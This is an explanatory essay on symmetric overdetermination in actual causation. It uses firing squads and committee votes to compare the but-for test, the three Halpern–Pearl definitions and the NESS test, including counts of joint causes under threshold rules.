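# Symmetric overdetermination: voters, firing squads and AI agents as individual or joint causes

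## Redundant causes and how structural models represent them

Symmetric overdetermination occurs when several acts contribute equally to an outcome that would still have occurred if any one of them had been absent. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have all studied it because the most natural test of whether one thing caused another gives an odd answer in these cases. The causation at issue is called actual causation. It holds between particular events, such as this throw and that broken window, rather than between kinds of event, as in "smoking causes lung cancer". People mostly make claims about actual causation after the fact (Hitchcock 2021, *Pearl on Actual Causation*), and they rely on them to judge moral responsibility and legal liability.

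Two cases illustrate the problem. In the first, ten marksmen fire live rounds at a prisoner at the same moment. Every shot hits, and any one of the wounds would have killed him. In the second, all eleven members of a committee vote for a motion that needs only six votes to pass. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) uses the same 11–0 vote, in an election that Mr. B wins against Mr. G. It also describes a firing squad of ten, but only one rifle is live and nobody knows which, so that puzzle concerns what each marksman believes, while the one here concerns causation.

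The but-for test, a standard tool of the common law, has trouble with redundant causes. An act is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would not have occurred without the act. If the third marksman had held his fire, the other nine bullets would still have struck the prisoner and he would have died. The same holds for each of the other nine men, so no single shot is a but-for cause of the death. Likewise, if one committee member had voted against the motion, it would have passed 10–1, so no single vote is a but-for cause of its passing.

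If a committee passes a motion 6–5, each of the six votes in favour is a but-for cause, because the motion would have failed 5–6 if any one supporter had switched. (The five votes against are not but-for causes of the passing, since the motion would have passed 7–4 if one opponent had switched.) If the motion passes 11–0, none of the votes is a but-for cause. It would be strange if five extra votes in favour stopped the first six from being causes. Chockler and Halpern are fairly relaxed about this particular result, since ordinary speakers might also call the cause of an 11–0 win "diffuse". But the shots and the votes had something to do with what happened, since the prisoner would have lived if nobody had fired, and the motion would have failed if nobody had supported it.

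Passing the but-for test is good evidence of causation, but failing it does not prove that causation is absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* calls David Lewis's 1973 theory the best known of those built on this kind of "would not have happened" reasoning. Even Lewis, as Hitchcock explains, took such dependence to be sufficient but not necessary for causation. Hitchcock traces the knowledge that the plain test is inadequate back to at least a 1925 article on proximate cause in the *Harvard Law Review*.

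### Overdetermination, joint necessity and preemption

Some outcomes with several contributors need all of them. For example, a clerk and a customer open a lock that requires each of them to turn a key. If either had not turned her key, the lock would have stayed shut, so each turn of a key is a but-for cause. This is joint necessity, and the 6–5 vote is another example, with six contributors instead of two.

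Joint necessity and overdetermination can involve exactly the same actual events. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives an example in which lightning strikes a forest, an arsonist drops a lit match, and the forest burns down. In one version, either the lightning or the match would have been enough to cause the fire, while in the other, both were needed. The versions differ only in what would have happened had the lightning or the match been missing, so footage of the fire could not by itself show which version is true.

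In preemption, by contrast, one act brings about the outcome and cuts off a backup that would also have sufficed. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window. Suzy's rock arrives slightly earlier and smashes it, and Billy's flies through the empty frame. The but-for test fails here too, since Billy's rock would have broken the window if Suzy had not thrown. Yet almost everyone readily agrees that Suzy's throw broke the window and Billy's did not. In another version, Billy lets Suzy go first and would have thrown only if she had not, so he never throws.

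*Overdetermining Causes* (Schaffer 2003) adopts Lewis's vocabulary for these cases, in which preemption and overdetermination are both kinds of redundant causation. Overdetermination is symmetric because the redundant events are on a par, whereas in preemption only one of them causes the outcome. Lewis's definition of redundancy requires that each event would have caused the outcome without the others. The marksmen meet this condition, but the committee members do not, because a single vote is not enough to pass a motion. The wider sense of "symmetric overdetermination" includes the committee, since it requires only that the contributors be on a par and that the outcome would still have occurred if any one of them had been absent.

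Treating redundant causes as on a par assumes something substantial about the physical facts. If one bullet had killed the prisoner half a second before the other nine arrived, the squad would be a case of preemption. Some philosophers think that rocks and bullets are almost never exactly on a par, and others think that overdetermination is impossible. Votes are easier to treat as on a par because the chair counts them together, whatever order the hands went up in.

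### Variables, equations, context and intervention

A structural model represents such cases so that questions about what would have happened under different conditions have definite answers. It consists of variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on the others, including when someone intervenes from outside. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, sees clarity as the main benefit, because people who disagree about a cause can then argue over which model fits the world better rather than over what an English phrase such as "sufficient condition" means.

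For the squad, the variables S1 to S10 represent the ten shots. Each has the value 1 if the corresponding marksman fires and 0 if he does not. D is 1 if the prisoner dies and 0 if he lives. McDonald explains in *Causal Models and Metaphysics* that the values of a variable must exclude one another and together cover every possibility, because a variable in such a model always has exactly one value.

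Something has to make the marksmen fire, and the model needs to stop somewhere. So let U be 1 if the officer gives the order and 0 if he does not. U is an exogenous variable, which means that factors outside the model fix its value. The shots and the death are endogenous: their values follow from the equations. A setting of the exogenous variables is a context, and in the actual context U = 1. The equations are:

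S1 = U, S2 = U, …, S10 = U

D = max(S1, S2, …, S10)

The maximum of a row of ones and zeros is 1 if the row contains at least one 1, so the equation for D is an "or". The prisoner dies if at least one marksman fires. If it took all ten bullets to kill him, the equation would use min instead of max, and the "or" would become an "and". The equals sign works in only one direction, like an assignment in a computer program, so the shots determine the death but not vice versa. As long as the equations contain no loops, they have exactly one solution in each context. When U = 1, all ten shots and D have the value 1.

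An intervention sets a variable to a value by force. One strikes out the variable's own equation, writes the chosen value in its place, leaves every other equation alone, and solves again. To find out what would have happened if the third marksman had not fired, strike out S3 = U and write S3 = 0. The standard notation for this step is S3 ← 0. U is still 1, so the other nine shots still have the value 1, and

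D = max(1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) = 1.

The prisoner dies.

Striking out the equation for the third marksman's shot ensures that the intervention changes only what lies downstream of that shot. The officer still gives the order, and only the third rifle stays silent. Without this step, someone might reason that the marksmen are disciplined, so if the third had not fired, it would have been because the officer never gave the order, in which case nobody would have fired and the prisoner would have lived. That may be a sensible guess about the officer, but it is the wrong way to work out what the third shot did.

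We can now state the but-for test exactly. Suppose that X has the value x and Y has the value y in the actual context. Then X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y if, for some other value x′, the intervention X ← x′ gives Y a value different from y. A shot has only one alternative value, so the calculation above completes the test for the third marksman and, by symmetry, for all ten.

### The committee as a threshold rule

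Let V1 to V11 be 1 for a vote in favour and 0 for anything else, and let P be 1 if the motion passes. Outside factors U1 to U11, which cover each member's reasons and mood, determine the votes. To keep two values per member, suppose that the rules require six votes in favour, whatever the number of abstentions, so that an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. (Halpern notes that one could equally give each voter a third value for not voting.) The equations are then V1 = U1 and so on up to V11 = U11, together with:

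P = 1 if V1 + V2 + … + V11 ≥ 6, and P = 0 otherwise.

In the actual context every Ui is 1, the sum is 11, and the motion passes. The intervention V1 ← 0 on the first member leaves the other ten voting equations unchanged. The sum falls to 10, which is still at least 6, so P = 1 and the first member's vote is not a but-for cause.

The squad and the committee are two cases of a threshold rule, under which the outcome occurs if at least t contributors act. If n contributors act and the outcome occurs, n is at least t. Removing one act leaves n − 1, which is less than t only when n equals t.

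| Case | Needed (t) | Acted (n) | But-for causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten marksmen | 1 | 10 | none |
| Two rocks hitting together | 1 | 2 | none |
| Committee, 11–0 | 6 | 11 | none |
| Committee, 7–4 | 6 | 7 | none |
| Committee, 6–5 | 6 | 6 | all six |
| Lock with two keys | 2 | 2 | both |

Under a threshold rule, therefore, either every contributor is a but-for cause or none is. If there is even one more act than the threshold requires, none is, so no individual voter is a but-for cause in the 7–4 vote, just as in the 11–0 vote.

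The all-or-none pattern depends on the contributors having equal weight. Halpern (2015) mentions in passing a rule under which a candidate wins if voter A and at least two of the voters B, C, D and E support him. If all five support him, A's vote is a but-for cause, because the candidate would lose without it. None of the other four votes is a but-for cause, because removing any one of them would still leave him with A and three others.

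Preemption needs more than a threshold rule. If one writes only that the window breaks when Suzy throws or Billy throws, the result is the equation for a squad of two, in which Suzy and Billy are interchangeable. This bare model gets the actual facts right, and Hitchcock observes that it gets the counterfactuals right too. It leaves out whose rock did the work. The usual remedy is to add a variable for each rock's hitting the window:

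- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The window breaks if either rock hits.

When both throw, Suzy's rock hits and Billy's does not, and the model now represents this difference. If we intervene so that Suzy does not throw, Billy's rock hits and the window still breaks, so the but-for test still fails. If we model the firing squad with only an "or", we therefore assume that no marksman's bullet arrived before the others.

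### Each a cause, part of a cause, or no cause

Structural models explain causation using equations that are already causal, which may look circular. Halpern replies that the equations describe only the effects of interventions, and that people usually agree about those. Everybody can agree that one bullet kills, that six votes carry a motion, and that ten bullets were fired or eleven votes cast, and still disagree about what caused the death or the decision. Identifying the actual causes from the equations also requires a definition of actual cause, and the but-for test is only the simplest candidate.

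The but-for test, applied to one act at a time, counts none of the shots as a cause of the death and none of the votes as a cause of the decision. Few people accept that. Schaffer, discussing two rocks thrown at a window, remarks that the window did not just burst on its own account. He sees two plausible views of the throws. On the first, which he calls individualism, each throw is a cause of the shattering. On the second, which he calls collectivism, the throws are a cause only when taken together. Hitchcock reports that most people judge each throw to be a cause, but allows in a footnote that the throws may instead be parts of a joint cause. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl have built definitions of actual cause on structural models, and the 2001, 2005 and 2015 versions disagree about whether each act is a cause or only part of one.

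So the prisoner would have died even if any one of the marksmen had not fired, and the vote would have had the same result even if any one committee member had not taken part. This leaves open whether each of them still caused the outcome, was only part of what caused it, or caused nothing at all.

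## Whether each voter or shooter is a cause under the three Halpern–Pearl definitions

The three Halpern–Pearl definitions all loosen the but-for test by allowing us to fix the values of some other variables before we ask whether the outcome would have occurred without an act. They differ over which values we may choose. Under the original definition of 2001 and the updated one of 2005, we may suppose that other people acted differently than they did, so each shot and each vote is a cause on its own. Under the modified definition of 2015, we may only hold other variables at their actual values, so no single shot from the squad and no single vote in the 11–0 win is a cause, but groups of them are.

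### The clauses that all three share

A candidate cause can be one act or several acts taken together, so X is a list of one or more variables, and x gives their values in the candidate cause. The symbol φ stands for the outcome, such as D = 1, and ¬φ for its absence. The expression (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in model M and context u. An intervention goes in square brackets, so (M, u) ⊨ [S3 ← 0] (D = 1) means that the prisoner would still have died if the third marksman had not fired.

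Each definition has three clauses, AC1, AC2 and AC3, and X = x is an actual cause of φ if it satisfies all of them. AC1 and AC3 have the same wording in all three definitions:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The candidate cause and the outcome both actually happened.
- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller selection of the acts in X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 excludes events that didn't happen, such as a shot by a marksman who never fired. AC3 excludes causes with unnecessary parts. Halpern points out that without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause.

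A single act always satisfies AC3, but a group of two or more acts satisfies it only if no smaller set of those acts satisfies the other two clauses. A group that satisfies all three clauses is a joint cause, and each act in it is part of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call such an act a "partial cause" in *Actual Causality*, their review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name.

The remaining condition, AC2, contains the actual test. The but-for test is the special case of AC2 in which we fix no other variables, and Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three definitions. So each of the six votes that carry a motion 6–5 is a cause under all three, as is each of the two keys that open the lock.

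### Supposing that others had acted differently

In the original definition, AC2 has two parts. The first is a but-for test under a contingency:

- AC2(a): We can divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z, and find values x′ for X and w for W such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.

That is, for some setting w of the variables in W, changing X would have prevented the outcome. The values in w need not be the actual ones.

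Suppose two marksmen both fire at a prisoner, with D = max(S1, S2). To test the first man's shot, we put S2 in W and set it to 0, which means the second man holds his fire. If the first man also holds his fire, D = max(0, 0) = 0 and the prisoner lives, so the first shot satisfies AC2(a).

AC2(a) would let in too much if it stood alone. Suzy and Billy show why. Billy's rock flew through an empty frame, but if we suppose that Suzy did not throw, the breaking of the window depends on Billy's throw, so he would count as a cause of the damage. The second part of AC2 blocks this:

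- AC2(b): Let z be the actual values of the variables in Z. For every selection Z′ of variables from Z, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z] φ.

AC2(b) requires that when X keeps its actual value, the outcome still occurs under the contingency, even if we reset any of the variables in Z to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition. The model has a variable for whether his rock hits the window, and its actual value is 0 because the rock did not hit. If Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and this variable is reset to 0, the window stays intact.

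The first marksman's shot does not have this problem. With S2 at 0 and S1 at its actual value of 1, D = max(1, 0) = 1. The only other variable in Z is D itself, and restoring it to its actual value of 1 changes nothing. His shot satisfies both parts of AC2, so it is a cause of the death, and by symmetry so is the second man's. For the full squad of ten, the same reasoning applies to each marksman if we suppose that the other nine held their fire.

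In the committee, we need a contingency in which the first member's vote decides the matter. Let W contain the votes of members 7 to 11 and set all five to 0. Members 1 to 6 are still in favour. If the first member switches, the count is

0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 5,

and the motion fails. If she votes as she actually did, the count is 6 and it passes. Putting any of the votes of members 2 to 6 back to their actual values makes no difference, since they have those values already. Her vote is therefore a cause of the motion's passing, and so is each of the other ten.

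We must switch exactly five colleagues, but it can be any five. If we switch only four, the motion passes whatever the first member does, so AC2(a) fails. If we switch six, the motion is lost whatever she does, so AC2(b) fails.

Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case that led to the 2005 update. A loads B's gun, but B does not shoot. C loads and fires his own gun, and the prisoner dies. The equation is D = 1 if A loads and B shoots, or if C shoots. We would not want to call A's loading a cause of the death, since the gun that A loaded never went off. But consider the contingency in which B does shoot and C does not. The death then depends on whether A loaded the gun, and A's act satisfies both parts of the original AC2. To exclude it, the updated definition strengthens the second part:

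- AC2(bᵘ): The outcome must still occur when X keeps its actual value and we carry out only some of the changes in the contingency. That is, for every selection W′ of variables from W and every selection Z′ from Z, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z] φ.

Suppose that C does not shoot and that B still does not shoot. A's loading the gun is then not enough to kill the prisoner, so it is not a cause under the stricter clause. The clause makes no difference to the marksmen or the committee members. If we make only some of the changes in their contingencies, more people fire or vote in favour than if we make them all, so the outcome still occurs.

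Neither of these definitions produces joint causes in our two cases. Each marksman satisfies AC2 by himself, so a pair of marksmen is not minimal and AC3 rules it out. Under the original definition, we can always take causes to be single events, a result that Halpern credits to Hopkins and to Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz. The updated definition allows joint causes in some models, but a proposition in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) shows that there are none when no other variable in the model affects the candidate acts. Our shots and votes meet this condition because they depend only on outside factors.

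### Holding variables at their actual values

When people argue that Suzy broke the window and Billy did not, they point to what happened: her rock hit the glass and his did not. Halpern gives this as the motivation for the modified definition, which replaces both parts of AC2 with a single condition:

- AC2(aᵐ): There is a set W of variables, whose actual values are w, and there are values x′ for X such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.

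We may still hold some variables fixed while we change X, but only at their actual values. The definition has no second part because, if X and the variables we hold fixed all keep their actual values, nothing changes and the outcome occurs.

We can show that Suzy's throw is a cause just by freezing a variable at its actual value. Billy's rock did not hit the window, so we hold "Billy's rock hits" at 0. If Suzy then does not throw, neither rock hits and the window does not break. No such freezing makes the window's breaking depend on Billy's throw.

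Freezing can also matter in a vote. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines a voter who always votes the opposite way to one particular person. Suppose Anna and Bert are on the committee, and Bert always votes the opposite way to Anna. Anna votes in favour, Bert votes against, and the motion passes 6–5. If Anna had voted against, Bert would have voted in favour and the motion would still have passed 6–5, so her vote is not a but-for cause. But if we freeze Bert's vote at "against" and then switch Anna's, only five votes in favour remain and the motion fails, so her vote is a cause under the modified definition.

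In the plain squad and the plain committee, freezing variables makes no difference. If S1 is set to 0 in the case of the two marksmen, S2 is still 1, whether we freeze it or leave it to its own equation, and the prisoner dies. The first shot alone therefore fails AC2(aᵐ), and so does the second for the same reason. If S1 and S2 are both set to 0, the prisoner lives, so the pair satisfies AC2(aᵐ). The pair also satisfies AC3, because neither shot passes alone. The two shots are therefore a joint cause of the death, and each is only part of a cause.

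With ten marksmen, the joint cause consists of all ten shots. No smaller set qualifies, because the prisoner would still die if even one marksman fired.

In the committee, any six of the eleven votes form a joint cause, because switching them leaves only five and the motion fails. Five votes are too few, since switching them leaves six and the motion still passes. Each committee member is therefore part of many overlapping joint causes, whereas the marksmen are all part of the same one.

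### How large a joint cause is under a threshold rule

The same counting works for every threshold rule in which the contributors act independently of one another. Suppose that n people acted and that the outcome needed at least t of them. If we change k of the acts, n − k are left. The outcome fails to occur when

n − k < t,

which, since these are whole numbers, is the same as k ≥ n − t + 1. A group with fewer than n − t + 1 members therefore fails AC2(aᵐ). A group with more than that passes AC2(aᵐ) but fails AC3, because we could drop a member and still prevent the outcome. Adding someone who did not act would not help either, since changing what that person did could only bring in another contributor. So every joint cause has exactly n − t + 1 members, and any n − t + 1 of the actual contributors make one up. When n = t, the formula gives 1, and each act is a cause on its own.

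The number of such groups is the number of ways to choose n − t + 1 people out of n. The number of groups that include a particular contributor is the number of ways to choose the other n − t members from the remaining n − 1 people. In the 11–0 vote, there are 252 ways to choose the other five members from the remaining ten voters.

| Case | Acted (n) | Needed (t) | Causes, original and updated | Acts in each cause, modified | Number of causes, modified | Causes that include a given contributor, modified |
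|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten marksmen | 10 | 1 | 10 single shots | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Committee, 11–0 | 11 | 6 | 11 single votes | 6 | 462 | 252 |
| Committee, 9–2 | 9 | 6 | 9 single votes | 4 | 126 | 56 |
| Committee, 6–5 | 6 | 6 | 6 single votes | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Under the modified definition, joint causes get larger as the majority grows. In the 6–5 vote, each supporter is a cause by herself. If one opponent had switched sides, making the vote 7–4, the causes would have been the 21 pairs of supporters. Each supporter would then have been only part of a cause, whereas under the plain but-for test, no individual supporter would have been a cause.

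Under the modified definition, a joint cause is a group whose change would have prevented the outcome. It need not be large enough to bring the outcome about by itself. In the 11–0 vote, the number of votes needed to pass the motion and the number of changes needed to defeat it both happen to be six. In the 9–2 vote, passing the motion still takes six votes, but a joint cause has only four members, because four changes would have defeated it.

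Some people will find 462 causes of one committee decision too many. *What caused what?* (2017), which develops a rival account from integrated information theory, objects that the Halpern–Pearl definitions can give an outcome many causes, each of which explains rather little. The rival account allows an outcome only one actual cause, the one with the strongest causal link to it. Under a rule with threshold t, that cause is a group of exactly t active contributors. When more than t people acted, several such groups tie for the strongest link, and the account leaves undetermined which of them is the cause. With eleven votes in favour there are again 462 candidates, so requiring a single cause does not remove the multiplicity, which arises because the voters are interchangeable.

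### Every part of a cause is a cause under the older definitions

The results for the squad and the committee look further apart than they are. Halpern proves that if an act is part of a cause under the modified definition, it is a cause under both the original and the updated ones. (An act that forms a cause alone counts as a part of it for this purpose.)

The committee example illustrates the proof. Members 1 and 7 to 11 form a joint cause, and if all six switch, the motion fails. To show that member 1's vote is a cause under the original definition, we need a contingency in which it is decisive. We get one by having the other five members of the joint cause switch. If member 1 then switches too, the motion fails. If she does not, it passes, because otherwise those five switches would have defeated it without her and the group of six would not have been minimal.

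In general, suppose that X1 belongs to a joint cause with members X1 to Xk under the modified definition. The outcome then fails to occur if all k acts change while certain other variables stay frozen at their actual values. For the older definitions, we use the changes to X2 to Xk, together with the frozen variables, as the contingency. Changing X1 as well prevents the outcome, which satisfies AC2(a). We also need the outcome to occur when X1 keeps its actual value. If it did not, changing X2 to Xk with X1 frozen would be enough to prevent the outcome, and this smaller group would pass the modified test, which AC3 rules out. The same argument covers the other variables that AC2(b) allows us to put back to their actual values, since putting a variable back freezes it. It also covers the updated clause, under which we may undo some of the changes to X2 to Xk, because if the outcome then failed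 to occur, an even smaller group would pass.

The theorem does not hold in the other direction. When A loads the gun that B never fires, the loading is a cause under the original definition but not even part of a cause under the modified one. In an example from Dyrkolbotn, the modified definition also disagrees with the updated one. Bob dies if he receives at least one full dose of poison. Jane gives him half a dose and Julie gives him a whole one, and each of them could have given any percentage of a dose. Under the original and updated definitions, Jane's poison is a cause of Bob's death, because it would have been decisive if Julie had given him only half a dose. Under the modified definition, Julie's dose is a cause by itself, because Bob would have lived without it. Jane's dose is not a cause by itself, and it is not part of a cause either, because AC3 excludes the pair when Julie's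 dose is enough.

Dyrkolbotn finds this hard to accept and gives two variations that make it look worse. In the first, Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose. Bob would then still have received a full dose if Julie alone had acted differently, so both women would have to act differently to save him, and Jane becomes part of a joint cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why the status of Jane's act should depend on what else Julie could have done. In the second variation, Mary and Mia replace Julie, and each gives Bob 99 per cent of a dose. Any two of the three poisoners would now have to act differently to save him, so Jane is again part of a cause, although her share of the total has fallen from a third to about a fifth.

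He blames the minimality clause, and says he has seen no argument for minimality as a principle of causal reasoning. He would instead presume that a contributor is a cause unless some variable in the model records how something blocked the contribution, as "Billy's rock hits" does for Billy. The example is a good reason not to use "part of a cause" as a general substitute for "contributor". But it does not apply to the squad or the committee, where all contributions have equal weight and everyone who acted is a cause under the older definitions and part of a cause under the modified one.

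### Whether "part of a cause" is just another name for "cause"

People do not normally talk about parts of causes, and Halpern suggests that what they call causes are often parts of causes under the modified definition. According to Beckers's *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Halpern proposes in his 2016 book to treat "cause" and "part of a cause" as synonyms when applying that definition. Each marksman is then a cause of the death, and each voter a cause of the decision, as under the older definitions.

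A drawback of this reading is that it does not distinguish between two versions of the forest fire example. In the first, the lightning and the match were both needed, so the equation is FF = min(L, MD) and each event is a but-for cause. All three definitions therefore count each as a cause on its own. In the second, either was enough, so the equation is FF = max(L, MD). The original and updated definitions still count each as a cause, but under the modified definition only the lightning and the match together are a cause.

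Under the modified definition, an "or" in the equation leads to an "and" in the cause because a joint cause lists what would have had to change for the outcome not to occur. If either the lightning or the match is enough to start a fire, one has to remove both to prevent it, but if the fire needs both, removing one is enough. Halpern thinks it is arguably a merit of the modified definition that it distinguishes these two fires, and arguably a merit of the older definitions that they count the lightning and the match as causes outright. Reading "part of a cause" as "cause" gains the second merit but loses the first. It also loses the difference between a 6–5 win and an 11–0 win, which Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility restores by giving each of the eleven voters in the 11–0 win only 1/6.

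Counting parts of causes as causes also removes an advantage that Halpern claims for the modified definition. In one example, an assassin has poison but decides not to use it. A bodyguard who does not know this puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and the victim drinks it and survives. Halpern thinks most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival. The original and updated definitions count it as a cause, because it would have been decisive if the assassin had used the poison. The modified definition counts it only as part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint.

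The victim survives if the assassin refrains or the bodyguard adds the antidote, and both happened. This case has the same structure as the two marksmen, with survival in place of death. A definition based only on the equations and the actual values therefore cannot classify the marksman as a cause and the bodyguard as a non-cause. Halpern separates the two cases by adding information about what is normal. Under an extension he developed with Hitchcock, we consider only possibilities at least as normal as what actually happened, and he argues that this rules out a world with poison and no antidote. The bodyguard's act is then neither a cause nor part of one.

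Using "cause" as a synonym for "part of a cause" therefore works as a translation into everyday speech, but it should not replace the original terms. Someone who says that the third marksman caused the death can mean that his shot was part of a joint cause, and can record separately that this cause had ten members. Beckers similarly follows Halpern's suggestion when judging examples, but keeps "cause" and "part of a cause" apart when stating theorems.

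### Changing other people's votes in imagination

The two older definitions count a voter in an 11–0 win as a cause because the result would have depended on her vote if five of her colleagues had voted the other way. That supposition may be very unrealistic if the motion was uncontroversial. It is also unclear why votes that nobody cast should matter to what caused the actual result.

In *Causes and Explanations*, the paper that set out the updated definition, Halpern and Pearl explain contingent dependency with an example of two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns the house down shortly before fire B would have. The destruction does not depend on fire A in the actual situation, but it does under the contingency that firefighters reach the house after A and before B. Halpern and Pearl allow this kind of dependency because effects do not always depend on their causes in the actual situation.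 However, the destruction also depends on fire B under the contingency that nobody started fire A. To avoid counting fire B as a cause, they admit only contingencies that do not interfere with the active causal processes, and AC2(b) is their attempt to make this restriction precise.

Dyrkolbotn calls the imagined change of votes "make-believe", but he does not reject all of it. He observes that people defend the claim that a vote for the winner mattered by asking what would have happened if the winner had had less support, and that most of us accept this even when the result was far from close. His example is the election of Donald Trump. A person who voted for Trump in Pennsylvania, Florida or even Texas contributed to his becoming president, but a person who voted for him in New York, which Trump lost, did not. We can imagine a distribution of votes in which the New York vote would have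 been decisive, but only by turning other candidates' voters into Trump voters, and Dyrkolbotn rules out this kind of make-believe. On his view, we may change only acts that are themselves causes of the outcome.

His restriction has more force against the original definition than against the updated one. In a model that contains only the votes and the final result, the New York vote is a cause under the original definition, since any contingency that makes it decisive will do. Under the updated definition, the outcome must survive when we carry out only part of the contingency. Take away enough of Trump's support elsewhere for New York to decide the election, but leave the other New Yorkers' votes as they were. Trump then loses New York and with it the presidency, so the vote fails AC2(bᵘ). (With three candidates on one ballot, the updated definition can be more permissive.)

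Beckers has a different complaint about the second part of AC2 in both older definitions. Halpern describes it as a sufficiency condition, but the events that are supposed to suffice for the outcome include the contingency, which need not have happened. In the committee example, we show that the first member's vote suffices to pass the motion given five votes against, but nobody voted against. Beckers therefore prefers the modified definition, which holds variables fixed only at their actual values.

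The modified definition still relies on imagined votes. To show that six votes form a joint cause, we suppose that all six members voted the other way. To show under the original definition that one of those members is a cause by herself, we suppose that the other five voted the other way and then that she did too. Both cases use the same imagined meeting, with five votes for the motion and six against. The original definition treats five of the changed votes as background and counts only the sixth as the cause, while the modified definition counts all six together. Anyone who objects to imagining this meeting has to give up both results and is left with the but-for test, under which no individual vote is a cause.

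## Acts that suffice together and acts whose absence would have prevented the outcome

Under the modified definition, a joint cause is a group of acts whose change would have prevented the outcome. Lawyers have a test that starts instead with groups of acts that were enough to bring about the outcome. An act counts as a cause if at least one of those groups would not have been enough without it. Both tests pick out the same marksmen and committee members but group them differently, and in some other cases the tests give different answers about who was involved.

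### The NESS test

NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Halpern credits the original idea to the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and its detailed development to the legal scholar Richard Wright. Wright gives no mathematical version, so Halpern offers his own reading. An act A is a cause of an outcome B if there is a set S of events such that:

- every event in S actually occurred, and A is one of them
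- S is sufficient for B
- S without A is not sufficient for B.

For now, let "sufficient" mean that the acts in the set guarantee the outcome whatever the other contributors do.

To show that the third marksman's shot is a cause of the prisoner's death, we let S contain only that shot. One bullet is enough to kill him, so S is sufficient for his death. If we remove the shot, S is empty and no longer sufficient, because it leaves open whether anybody fires. The same argument applies to each of the other nine shots.

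For the first committee member in the 11–0 vote, we let S contain the votes of members 1 to 6. These six votes carry the motion however members 7 to 11 vote. Without her vote, the other five votes in S don't guarantee that the motion passes, because she and members 7 to 11 might all vote against it. Her vote is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is everyone else's.

The test allows S to contain unnecessary acts, as long as A is necessary for S to be sufficient. If we remove unnecessary acts from S one at a time until none are left, we never remove A, because no part of S without A is sufficient. (If some part were, S without A would contain it and so be sufficient too.) This leaves a minimal sufficient set, meaning a sufficient set in which every member is necessary. So an act passes the NESS test exactly when it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

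### Groups that suffice and groups that block

A blocking set is a set of actual acts whose joint change would have prevented the outcome. When the acts affect the outcome directly and do not affect one another, freezing variables at their actual values makes no difference, so the joint causes under the modified definition are the minimal blocking sets. Under a threshold rule, where any t of the n acts suffice, a minimal sufficient set has t members and a minimal blocking set has n − t + 1.

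| Case | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal blocking sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ten marksmen | 10 sets of one shot | 1 set of ten shots |
| Committee, 11–0 | 462 sets of six votes | 462 sets of six votes |
| Committee, 9–2 | 84 sets of six votes | 126 sets of four votes |
| Committee, 6–5 | 1 set of six votes | 6 sets of one vote |

The 11–0 vote is a confusing example to learn from, because both columns contain the same 462 groups. Any six of the eleven votes are a joint cause because changing six votes would have defeated the motion, but a reader will naturally assume it is because six votes are enough to carry it. The columns also match whenever an odd number of people vote unanimously under simple majority rule. In the squad, the group sizes differ as much as they can, since one shot is enough to kill the prisoner and ten changes are needed to save him.

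*What caused what?* allows only one cause for each outcome. That cause belongs in the first column, since it is a group just large enough to meet the threshold. The account identifies it by averaging over all possible states of the other contributors, whereas the Halpern–Pearl definitions require only one suitable contingency. The account leaves ties between groups undecided. That may be tolerable for a committee, but for the firing squad it means that exactly one marksman's shot caused the death and nothing about the case determines whose.

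### Why the two tests pick out the same people

We can prove that an act belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal blocking set. The proof assumes that each person either acts or does not, that the acts affect the outcome directly and do not affect one another, and that an extra act can never stop the outcome from occurring.

If more support never hurts, the worst that the other people can do is nothing. A set of actual acts is therefore sufficient if the outcome occurs when only the members of that set act. A set is blocking if the outcome does not occur when its members refrain and everyone else does what they actually did. Two facts follow:

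- If a set of actual acts is not sufficient, all the actual acts outside it form a blocking set, and if a set is not blocking, all the actual acts outside it form a sufficient set.
- A sufficient set and a blocking set always have an act in common. Otherwise we could change every act in the blocking set and leave the sufficient set intact, and the outcome would both occur and not occur.

Now suppose that an act x belongs to a minimal sufficient set S.

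1. Remove x from S. Since S was minimal, the remainder is not sufficient.
2. All the actual acts outside the remainder therefore form a blocking set. This set contains x but no other member of S.
3. Drop acts from the blocking set until it is minimal, and call the result B.
4. B must have an act in common with S, and x is the only one available. So x belongs to B.

The proof of the converse has the same form. Suppose x belongs to a minimal blocking set B, and let B′ be B without x. B′ does not block the outcome, so the actual acts outside B′ form a sufficient set. That set contains a minimal sufficient set, which must share an act with B. The only act they can share is x, so x belongs to a minimal sufficient set.

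In the 9–2 vote, let members 1 to 9 be the supporters, let S be the votes of members 1 to 6, and let x be member 1's vote. Removing x from S leaves the votes of members 2 to 6. The other four supporting votes, those of members 1, 7, 8 and 9, form a minimal blocking set.

The contributors can have unequal weight. Suppose a candidate wins if voter A and at least two of B, C, D and E support him, and all five do. Each of the six minimal sufficient sets contains A and two of the others. The minimal blocking sets are A alone and any three of the other four. Every voter belongs to at least one set of each kind, although only A can block the result alone.

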